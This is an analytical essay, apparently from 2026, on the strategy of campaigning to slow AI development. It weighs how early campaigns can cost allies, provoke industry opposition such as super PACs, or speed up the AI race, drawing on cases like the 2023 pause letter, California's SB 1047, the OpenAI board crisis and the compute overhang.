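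None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, which helps explain why Zuckerberg could sign two weeks after objecting to a slowdown. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished. If Sacks's view prevails, the accord could make a law less likely.

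The clearest actual slowdown was at Anthropic. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company postponed the training run and moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects that included alignment. The models it already sells are unaffected. By Lifland's estimates, postponing the run gains a few days and the 14-day wait a few weeks at most, though moving the staff may add some time. Amodei still rejects a pause, and his proposed law is only an outline. If he was right in September about the swarm, the danger could arrive between March and September 2027. The accord's internal standards are due before then, but a law that takes even one year to pass would come too late.

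### Whether earlier work made the speed possible

One reading of these events encourages people who want to wait. Few governments or companies seemed interested in slowing AI at the start of the year, but by the end of September the heads of several leading companies had backed the idea and six companies had made joint promises to the president. They did this under the pressure of a visible failure, without a decade of campaigning. On this reading, a movement that keeps its reputation can wait for an alarming event and then move very quickly.

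On the other reading, more of the credit belongs to people who had started earlier. The AI Futures Project had published a detailed plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040 before the employees wrote their letter. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), Vice President JD Vance had read the group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*. Amodei could propose outside evaluators because organisations such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, already existed. He took the idea of placing evaluators inside companies from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

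The progress so far fits the second reading slightly better. Companies quickly agreed to audits and evaluators, which others had already developed. Limits on the pace of AI and a verified agreement with China have hardly advanced, and both would need tools that don't exist yet. But audits are also cheap and don't stop a company from competing, so companies might have accepted them first anyway.

Lifland and colleagues provide a small example of both. Their plan for 2040 assumed that an international agreement would come before serious regulation at home. When the letter made American regulation look more likely, they produced domestic proposals in less than a week. They could do this because they had spent months on related questions, but they warned that the new ideas were much less polished than the old plan.

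Amodei would reject the suggestion that everyone should have slowed down earlier. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument against stopping early to do alignment research on existing models, but it does not apply to training auditors, drafting laws or working out how to verify a treaty, which take years and do not require a powerful model.

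The events of 2026 therefore give some support to early preparation, but they are weak evidence about early public campaigning. We cannot know whether the Hugging Face incident would have been enough to produce the accord without the warnings of 2023. The companies also agreed to so little that even if earlier campaigns strongly influenced the accord, it would not follow that those campaigns did much to slow AI.

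## How acting early can cost allies and provoke opposition

Early campaigning can damage later work by losing allies and creating opponents. In the decision model, this damage would make up most of a campaign's *b*, the part of a later pivot's effect that a premature pivot destroys.

### How a demand can backfire

A campaign loses allies when it asks for something moderates cannot accept. Suppose a senator wants companies to test AI models before release, and a campaign group calls for a ban on new models. Journalists ask the senator about the ban. Supporting it would upset donors and colleagues, so the senator condemns it and publicly calls the group dangerous, perhaps more loudly than necessary, to distinguish testing from a ban. The senator will then find it awkward to work with the group later, even if the evidence changes.

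A campaign creates opponents when it shows an industry what it could lose. Companies rarely spend much on fighting a law that nobody has proposed. Once a bill comes close to passing, they hire lobbyists, find friendly experts and set up political funds, all of which can outlast the bill. A narrow defeat may be the worst result for the campaigners, because it leaves them with an organised opposition and no new law.

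Some of these costs would also come with acting later, since companies would fight a strict law in 2030 too. A loss belongs in *b* only if the later pivot would have gone better without the earlier one. That could be the case if clear evidence of danger would have won over the moderates by then, or if the industry would have had no time to organise.

### Leicht's argument against a data centre moratorium

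In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centres. AI companies need new data centres to train and run more powerful models, so the bill was a form of pause. The following week, Anton Leicht argued in *Press Play To Continue* (2026) that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose the bill.

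Leicht doubts that such a bill can pass. It would need 60 votes in the Senate, and its sympathisers are mainly on the left, like Sanders, and the populist right, like the Republican Josh Hawley. Ideas that appeal mainly to those two wings, such as a cap on credit card interest rates, have had little success. A similar coalition did resist federal attempts to override state AI laws, but it is easier to agree on stopping a law than on what a new one should contain.

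Even a bill that fails could do harm, because lawmakers can easily look moderate by condemning it. They can attack the moratorium to show that their own proposals are not hostile to technology. Two Democratic senators, Mark Warner and John Fetterman, denounced the bill within hours of its introduction, using terms that included "idiocy" and "China First".

Leicht thinks success would be worse. Groups that worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies have bigger constituencies than groups that worry about extinction, so the safety groups would lose most of the bargaining over details. Congress might stop construction but let companies go on developing stronger models internally. Its members would also want a victory before the presidential primaries rather than wait years for an international treaty. Chips, money and researchers would then move to other countries,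 perhaps out of reach of any democracy.

Defenders of radical demands often reply that such demands make moderate ones look reasonable, which sociologists call a positive *radical flank effect*. Leicht gives two reasons why it won't work here. First, no moderates are offering a gentler version of the pause. Warner and Fetterman rejected its premise, and a recent proposal from another Democrat, Elissa Slotkin, seemed to address different problems. Second, a diluted pause could be harmful because, without a treaty, it could move AI development abroad, whereas a weak climate law still cuts some emissions. Moderates are also more likely to adopt the popular worry about jobs than the unpopular one about catastrophe.

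The point about dilution is the more convincing of the two. Leicht's own programme is moderate. It starts with transparency rules and whistleblower protections, then adds independent assessment of AI companies, and then narrow laws for any problems the assessors find. A proposed moratorium could make that programme look mild by comparison. Two hostile statements also don't show that the bill lost any votes, since nobody knows what Warner and Fetterman would otherwise have supported. Six months later, six companies promised the White House they would hire outside auditors, so the bill had not made such measures impossible.

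### What experiments on radical flanks found

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the effect in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, the first about animal rights and the second about climate change. Each participant read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group whose description never changed. The researchers separately varied whether the first group's aims and its tactics were radical or moderate.

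In the climate experiment, the group with radical aims wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year, while the group with moderate aims wanted to phase fossil fuels out of cars and heating over 15 years. The radical tactics were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at their employees' cars, and the moderate tactics were peaceful marches and teach-ins.

The table shows average support for the second group, which was always moderate. The figures for aims are simple averages across the two kinds of tactics.

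| First group | Animal rights (out of 7) | Climate (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics | 5.01 | 69.3 |
| Radical tactics | 5.25 | 73.2 |
| Moderate aims | 5.11 | 71.0 |
| Radical aims | 5.15 | 71.5 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group in both experiments by about a seventh of a standard deviation, a small effect. Participants who had read about thrown bottles saw the moderate group as less extreme and identified with it more. The effect was similar for Republicans and Democrats. Radical aims did not significantly change support for the moderate group, but they reduced support for the group that held them. In the animal rights experiment, that group's support fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it wanted to end all use of animal products.

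The campaign for an AI pause mostly has radical aims and ordinary tactics, such as marches, letters and bills. If these results carry over, the campaign will neither help nor hurt moderates much. Demanding a shutdown would then be unlikely to make an audit law much easier to pass or to discredit everyone else who works on AI risk.

The evidence is limited, though. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which Simpson and colleagues admit makes a favourable contrast more likely. Nobody in the experiments argued that the two groups were the same, as AI companies and politicians can. The participants were also members of the public, while Leicht's argument is mainly about senators, and a senator who depends on donors may react differently.

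### The pause letter of March 2023

Several campaigns have lasted long enough to show some of their consequences. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter gathered over 30,000 signatures, but no laboratory paused.

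The letter angered many researchers who study the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and the mistreatment of workers. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on a well-known paper about the dangers of language models replied that the letter ignored actual harms in favour of imaginary ones. According to *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), the dispute revealed a growing conflict between two groups that saw themselves as rivals. Those focused on present harms felt that talk of extinction took money and attention from real victims and helped companies recruit staff and shape regulation. Some had lost their jobs for raising concerns, often at companies that now invest heavily in alignment. Those worried about extinction felt that their critics mocked them without answering their arguments.

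Many of these grievances were older than the letter, so it can't have caused the whole split. But it put the two groups on opposite sides of a public argument when they might have worked together. Both distrusted the companies' promises, wanted more accountability, and saw competition as part of the problem.

Some of this hostility has lasted. *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, September 2026) compares AI safety researchers to people paid to worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and attack humans with drones, while nobody studies the ordinary risk of a drone hitting an airliner. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) is friendlier. Karpf, a longtime critic of the technology industry, agrees with Anthropic's Dario Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but does not trust AI companies to restrain themselves and wants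 regulators who can impose penalties. Many people who fear extinction would agree with that. Two writers are too few to represent the present-harms side, but they suggest that it is more willing to discuss slowing AI than to accept the people who first proposed it.

Governments also paid more attention to AI in the months after the letter. The Senate held hearings, President Biden issued an executive order, and the United Kingdom hosted an international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test models. The letter was only part of the cause, because ChatGPT was only a few months old, GPT-4 had just come out, and the leaders of the main AI companies soon signed their own statement about extinction. But if the failed demand made officials unwilling to hear about extreme risks, the effect was too small to notice that year. Some of the letter's critics saw the new attention as a setback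 because they thought officials were now focused on the wrong problem.

### California's vetoed bill

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required developers to write and follow safety plans, be able to shut their models down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. The state could sue a developer whose model caused a disaster, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

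The bill divided people who might have supported a weaker one. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, and so did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, warned that it would hurt universities and small companies. The legislature passed it anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

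Newsom then asked Li and two other experts to lead a study of what California should do instead. Their report recommended more transparency, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, that drew on it. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It leaves out the vetoed bill's audits, shutdown requirement and special power to sue over disasters.

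SB 1047 therefore delayed the cause by a year at most, and it may have helped. It led to the expert report, and after the fight over liability, a law requiring companies to publish documents looked modest. Anthropic had given SB 1047 only lukewarm approval after amendments, but it endorsed SB 53. This looks like the radical flank effect that Leicht thinks AI policy lacks, although both bills came from the same senator. Losing SB 1047's stronger provisions is a more lasting setback if a later bill could have won them. Nobody knows whether a legislature that first took up the subject in 2026, after AI agents had hacked a company, would have passed a stricter law than SB 53.

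### The industry's political funds

A month before Newsom signed SB 53, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of *super PACs*. These American political funds may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another large donor.

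SB 1047 was one reason for this, but there were others. Several states were writing AI laws, and in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a plan to block such laws for ten years. The cryptocurrency industry had also shown in 2024 that a large fund could frighten politicians. Technology companies would probably have organised by 2026 even if Wiener had never written a bill. It is more plausible that SB 1047 made them organise sooner and take state laws more seriously.

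Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April that they had raised more than $140 million. People who wanted stricter rules responded with their own network, Public First. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a related non-profit. Opposition can provoke a response too, so a campaigner who counts only the industry's new money will overestimate the damage.

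The two networks had their biggest fight in June 2026, in a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's counterpart to the California bills. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, which made the result less likely to deter other legislators from taking up the subject. That same month, Doug Fiefia, a Republican, won a race for the Utah state senate. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill and that he attacked the industry's money during the campaign.

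The AI industry did poorly in the November elections. Two funds linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, the most the industry spent on any competitive general election. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

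Funds of this kind can look more successful than they are. Molly White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that they give small amounts to candidates who are certain to win and then advertise a high success rate. The main cryptocurrency fund, Fairshake, claimed victory in 86 of 93 races, but it won only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. The day after the election, White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that cryptocurrency and AI funds had been on the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by then in which they had spent money. Cryptocurrency accounted for about two thirds of the two industries' total spending, so these figures are weaker evidence about AI than the South Carolina result is.

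The election was not a victory for AI safety. Democrats did well everywhere, and most Republicans supported by either AI network lost. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes part of the Democrats' success to anger about data centres, which may have little to do with concern about extinction. Leading the Future's donors are also rich enough to replenish its funds before the next election. SB 1047 and the laws that followed it helped to create a lasting opponent, but that opponent has not yet shown it can punish legislators who regulate AI.

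### The OpenAI board

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. A non-profit controlled the company at the time, and its directors owed their duty to its mission of making AGI benefit humanity, not to investors. The directors said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned after five days. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat.

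There is little evidence that OpenAI's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023 was a case of safety advocates using their power too soon, though people often cite it as one. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for part of the five days before Altman returned, wrote that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that later reviewed the firing attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. In 2024, Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said that Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT before its release, had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's startup fund and had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Safety therefore mattered to at least one director, but mainly because the board could not oversee it without honest information.

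Nothing public suggests that the directors acted because they expected dangerous AI soon, so this was probably not a pivot in the sense used here. It still shows what can happen when people use a rare power without preparing for the reaction. The directors had not won over the staff or Microsoft, and they never gave the public a convincing reason. Three of them permanently lost their positions, and with that the chance to act if a clearer danger appeared later.

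How much they lost is uncertain. If employees and an investor could reverse the board's decision in five days, its power over the company may have been weak all along, and the dismissal only revealed this. A board that had waited for an obvious safety failure might have had the staff's support. Or it might have faced the same revolt, since most employees would still have had a lot of money at stake.

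### Whether public support makes early campaigns safe

Katja Grace, who argues for the asymmetry premise, does not expect campaigning to backfire much. Grace writes that involving the public "is not very dangerous" and disagrees with people who imagine the public as a "wild and crazy god" that could do anything once it wakes.

Polls from 2026 support the view that the public is sympathetic to slowing AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) put the figure at 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, and found that only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, included in Our World in Data's November comparison of surveys, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Whatever senators think of it, a campaign to slow AI is therefore asking for something close to what most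 voters already want.

The AI industry's political funds appeared to expect that campaigning openly on AI would provoke opposition. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement in which an affiliate of Leading the Future promoted a Republican candidate as a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October, AI funds were changing tactics because both parties' voters had turned against them.

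However, agreeing with a poll question takes little commitment. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, concedes that most people who want AI to slow down do not yet consider the issue extremely important. A legislator can safely ignore an opinion that won't change anyone's vote, while a company with billions of dollars at stake will remember how that legislator voted. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that no candidate had clearly won or lost because of AI alone. The data centre votes suggest that people care more when AI affects their electricity bills or their town.

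Leicht could also cite those votes in partial reply to Grace. Public anger has been real and effective, but people have directed it at buildings more than at dangerous models, and Leicht fears a law that does the same. But the radical message has spread further than Leicht's argument would suggest. Yudkowsky and colleagues note that people as different as Steve Bannon, Whoopi Goldberg and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and that Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress. Such varied praise does not amount to 60 votes, but it makes voters less likely to come to see AI safety as one party's cause.

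The polls are also limited as evidence about early action because they date from after the summer's hacking incidents and more than three years of public warnings. They show that those warnings did not turn the public against slowing AI, but not that a campaign could count on the same sympathy if it named a date for the danger and that date passed without incident.

### Which losses lasted

The three OpenAI directors suffered the clearest permanent loss. Other people now hold their seats, and no evidence that emerges later will change that. The industry's political organisation will probably last too, though its election results have made it less frightening, and it might well have formed anyway. The quarrel with researchers who study AI's present harms has lasted more than three years, but some critics now also want to slow the race, even though they distrust the companies and safety groups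 that want to lead the effort.

Political access recovered much faster. Governments took more interest in AI risk after the failed pause letter, and California passed SB 53 a year after its governor vetoed the stronger SB 1047. These campaigns could try again because legislatures meet every year and a bill can return in a weaker form. This record suggests that *b* is above zero but not close to one. Some of the damage remains, since SB 53 lacks the strongest parts of SB 1047 and its supporters now have to plan for a hostile fund.

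Both estimates rest on famous cases, so they miss effects that leave no public record. An official may quietly stop answering a campaigner's calls, which would make *b* larger than it looks, or a legislative aide may learn to draft AI law while working on a bill that fails, which would make it smaller. Even a recovery as quick as California's takes a year, which may be too long if the danger is close.

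## How early warnings can speed up AI development

An early warning can make dangerous AI arrive sooner. Anyone who warns that AI could end the world also implies that it could be the most powerful technology ever built, and some listeners will want to build it themselves or get it for their country before a rival does. Restrictions can have a similar effect if they push AI work abroad, or if computing power accumulates while they last and companies use it all at once when they end.

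None of this counts against early action if the race would have started at the same time anyway.

### The companies that safety concerns helped to create

Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune from Skype, doubted that AI was dangerous until he spent four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky in March 2009. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he then invested in AI companies because he saw the technology as a threat and wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". One was DeepMind, which started in 2010, and Tallinn joined its board. Two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, had met another early investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference run by the organization now called MIRI. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

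Sam Altman and Elon Musk then worried that Google might build AGI. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2015 he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that, according to two of OpenAI's other founders, Musk feared Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". In a November email that OpenAI later published, Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. The founders announced OpenAI in December.

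These emails are good evidence of motive because the founders wrote them privately, before there was a company to defend. They also show rivalry with Google, and Altman had other reasons to be interested in AI. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) quotes him predicting that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Someone with that view might have started an AI company without hearing a warning.

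OpenAI intensified competition immediately. Altman reported that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's first employees. Musk later told the founders that they needed billions of dollars a year, though Fortune (2024) reports that he gave less than $45 million. Scott Alexander objected to OpenAI's openness within a week of its announcement. His Slate Star Codex essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) describes a world that prevents any one country from monopolising nuclear weapons by sending every household instructions for building one.

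Anthropic began in much the same way. Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020, partly because they thought it was putting commercial products ahead of safety research (Fortune, 2025). Tallinn, who had met Dario Amodei through MIRI, contacted him as soon as he heard, and later led a $124 million investment. Anthropic (2021) planned to spend the money on "computationally-intensive research" into large AI systems that people could steer and understand. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a major funder of AI safety, led the next round. Anthropic's founding was a pivot in the sense used here, because its founders thought AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, perhaps within a decade, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023).

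OpenAI's founders did not trust Google with AGI, and Anthropic's founders did not trust OpenAI with it, so each group started a competing company. When Tallinn invested in Anthropic, he thought it was great to have a company focused on safety, but "on the other hand, this is proliferation". By 2023 he had concluded that his plan to steer the industry by investing in it had failed.

### How much sooner AI arrived

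In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky is a fierce critic, which may have influenced what Altman wrote, but Altman should know why he started OpenAI.

DeepMind might have struggled without investors who already believed in AGI. If DeepMind had never existed, AI research would have lost some important work, but the boom would probably have begun at about the same time. In 2012 a university team in Toronto showed that neural networks running on ordinary gaming chips could recognise images far better than older methods, and Google, Facebook and Baidu all began hiring researchers in the field for commercial reasons.

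OpenAI may have made more difference. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and by 2021 Google had a capable chatbot that it had not released to the public. Meanwhile, OpenAI had spent heavily on making such models larger. Its release of ChatGPT in November 2022 started a race with Google and other companies. Another company would probably have done the same eventually, because the design was public and computing was getting cheaper. A plausible guess is that OpenAI brought the race forward by between a few months and three years, but nobody has measured this. Warnings about AI were also only part of the reason OpenAI existed.

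The case against Anthropic's early funders is weaker. Tallinn has since argued that Anthropic could have raised as much from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms, though safety-minded investors may have helped it to recruit. He has an interest in believing this, but investors had already seen from GPT-3 in 2020 what large language models could do. Tallinn also told Semafor that Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but held it back to work on safety. Anthropic therefore did little to start the boom, although its competition with other companies may have sped up AI development since then.

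Any acceleration has to be weighed against what these companies have done for safety. Amodei's call for a slowdown in 2026 attracted attention because he ran a leading AI company. If Anthropic did not exist, the same call might have come from someone who was not developing AI models and so had no work of their own to slow down.

Warnings are most likely to draw people into building AI when few yet believe it will be powerful. Yudkowsky's conversation with Tallinn in 2009 may have led to investment that no one else would have prompted. Investors who hear a speech about superintelligence in 2026 learn nothing new. Warnings therefore speed up AI development mainly when they come very early, and much of the resulting harm has already been done.

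### From warnings to national strategy

Governments may still have more warnings to react to. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that superintelligence could soon follow. He warned that people might lose control of such systems. He expected China's leaders to realise how much AGI mattered, and thought free countries might not survive if China got there first. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants to beat China, then started a hedge fund that now manages more than $1.5 billion.

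That November, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme for AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The essays may have influenced the plan, but this sequence of events does not show that they did.

American officials and companies were talking about an AI race with China long before 2024. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American defence contractors soon compared the contest to the space race. Also in 2017, Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting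 American technology could let Chinese companies get ahead.

Some of the people behind Trump's policy also rejected Aschenbrenner's main claim. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. He and his colleagues wanted the world to run on American technology, a goal that didn't require believing in superintelligence. Aschenbrenner did not start the AI race, though he may have persuaded some readers that winning it was worth more than they had thought.

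The safety community had a clearer influence on the Biden administration. Transformer traces the October 2022 controls on selling advanced chips to China partly to officials and advisers such as Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two research organisations that shaped the administration's thinking, as well as a fellowship that placed AI specialists in government. After ChatGPT, some officials came to believe that AGI was near and would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently. Safety researchers had discussed these ideas for years as reasons for caution.

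Even here, it is hard to say whether the warnings made AI arrive faster. Chip controls deepen the rivalry, which encourages both countries to hurry, but they also leave Chinese companies with less computing power. Transformer found little sign that China's government had joined a race to AGI. The government's main AI plan focuses on using AI throughout the economy and never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and the government has not tried to pool the country's computing power in one project.

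The race language has made it harder to argue for restraint in both the United States and China. Opponents of California's SB 1047 set up a website with money from Andreessen Horowitz, warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". At a conference in Shanghai just after the Action Plan came out, a Chinese participant complained that the plan's first line made life very difficult for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

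### China's reply to the slowdown proposal

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require Chinese cooperation. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and he asked Washington to keep withholding advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

An editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", as ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports. The foreign ministry's spokesperson was milder, warning against confrontation and "vicious competition" in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) without using the phrase "Cold War playbook". The commerce ministry was harsher, calling the essay further proof that America sought "technological hegemony", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI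 slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

Most of this anger was about the chip restrictions. Xiang Ligang, one of the Chinese commentators Stan cites, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen America's lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told reporters that Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety could mean if America also cut off its access to computing power. Relations were already bad. Two weeks before the essay, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), an account linked to China's state broadcaster had accused Anthropic of bad behaviour and demanded, before any serious talks, proof that American companies faced the same safety and audit rules.

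Another commentator, Liu Shaoshan, came closer to the idea that warnings themselves contribute to a race. He argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". A government is unlikely to let such a company slow down because a foreign competitor asks.

Some Chinese researchers feel the same pressure. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) includes a translation of a blog post that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote the day after Amodei's essay appeared. Liu expected AI to match his own specialised programming within a year, but saw no point in holding back because other companies would carry on. He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. But his complaint is about competition in general, and we cannot infer from one employee's blog post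 what the Chinese state will do.

These reactions don't show that China sped up its AI work because of the essay. Trump and Xi Jinping still planned to discuss AI at a meeting on 24 September, and the head of China's security ministry had recently called for a faster start on managing AI risks. The episode is better evidence that a call for cooperation is much less persuasive when it comes with a plan to keep the other side behind.

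### Work that moves elsewhere

If one country restricts AI, some of the work may move to another. China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining shows how quickly this can happen. Mining, like AI, uses warehouses full of specialised chips. About half of the world's mining power went offline within two months, but the total had recovered by the end of the year, and the United States hosted the largest share. Some miners carried on secretly in China.

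AI development is harder to move, because it needs thousands of closely connected chips and researchers who know how to use them. But companies can rent computing power in another country without moving anyone. Amodei asked Washington to crack down on remote access to data centres outside China, which suggests that chip controls had not fully stopped the work.

Relocation rarely makes AI arrive earlier than it would have without the restriction, since moving takes time and money. But AI may arrive somewhere with weaker rules, which is what Anton Leicht feared from a data centre moratorium. If the original government later tried to regulate, it could no longer reach the companies that had moved.

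### Compute overhang

A pause could also lead to a sudden jump in AI's abilities when it ends. Suppose that every year the number of AI chips doubles and better algorithms double what each chip can achieve. If companies always use the same share of their chips to train their largest model, the effective computing power behind it grows fourfold each year, or 64-fold in three years.

Suppose that governments ban the training of larger models for three years, but companies keep buying chips to serve customers and keep improving their algorithms in small experiments. When the ban ends, they have eight times as many chips, and their algorithms are eight times as efficient. They can immediately train a model with 64 times the effective computing power of the last one. This stock of unused power is a *compute overhang*.

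The new model arrives when it would have without the ban, but companies have not trained the models with 4 and 16 times the power that would have come in between. People have lost their chance to discover problems in those weaker models before facing the stronger one.

This example assumes that the ban changes nothing except training, which is unlikely. Investors build many data centres because they expect better models, so a ban would reduce their spending on chips. Researchers would also find it harder to improve algorithms if they could not test their ideas at full scale. The table shows how much these changes matter if normal growth resumes after the ban. The delay is how much later companies reach the 64-fold level than they would without a ban.

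| During a three-year ban | Jump when the ban ends | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms both double every year | 64 times | none |
| Chips grow 25% a year, algorithms double | about 16 times | about 1 year |
| Chips double every year, algorithms stall | 8 times | 1.5 years |
| Chips grow 25% a year, algorithms stall | about 2 times | about 2.5 years |

A longer overall delay to AI progress from a pause always means a smaller jump in capabilities afterwards. Critics of a pause therefore can't assume both that it would wreck investment and that it would leave a huge overhang. If a pause would cause an AI winter, as wolajacy fears, there is less reason to worry about a sudden jump afterwards.

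A ban's effect on chips depends on how long investors expect it to last. A six-month ban would hardly change their chip orders, but the jump afterwards would only be twofold, even if everything else kept growing at full speed. A ban that everyone expects to be permanent would cut investment sharply. The worst case is a ban that lasts for years while investors keep expecting it to end soon.

Progress on algorithms probably would not stop completely under a ban. Transformer reports that Chinese companies, which have fewer advanced chips than American ones, have concentrated on efficiency instead. The shortage seems to have given them a reason to improve their algorithms. But they could still train and sell new models, so their experience is weaker evidence of what researchers would do under a ban.

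The ban doesn't make dangerous AI arrive early in any of these cases. It could do so if companies came out of the ban panicking that their competitors were about to train an enormous model. If they put twice the usual share of their chips into the first new model, the jump in the worst case would be 128-fold, and AI would be about six months ahead of where it would have been without a ban.

All of this evidence is theoretical, since no government has ever banned large training runs. People have also used the argument selectively. In February 2023, OpenAI argued that building AGI sooner would be safer, partly because a smaller compute overhang would make takeoff slower. A year later, news outlets reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand the world's chip supply, which would make any future overhang larger.

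### Why lost time is hard to recover

Acceleration is the most serious challenge to the asymmetry premise because it harms everyone working on AI safety, whatever they plan to do later. Suppose a warning brings dangerous AI forward by a year, and 2,000 people would have worked on safety during that year. Together they lose 2,000 person-years of work, when they would have had the most advanced models to study. The condition for acting now leaves out this loss, so early action could do more harm than good even if *b* is zero.

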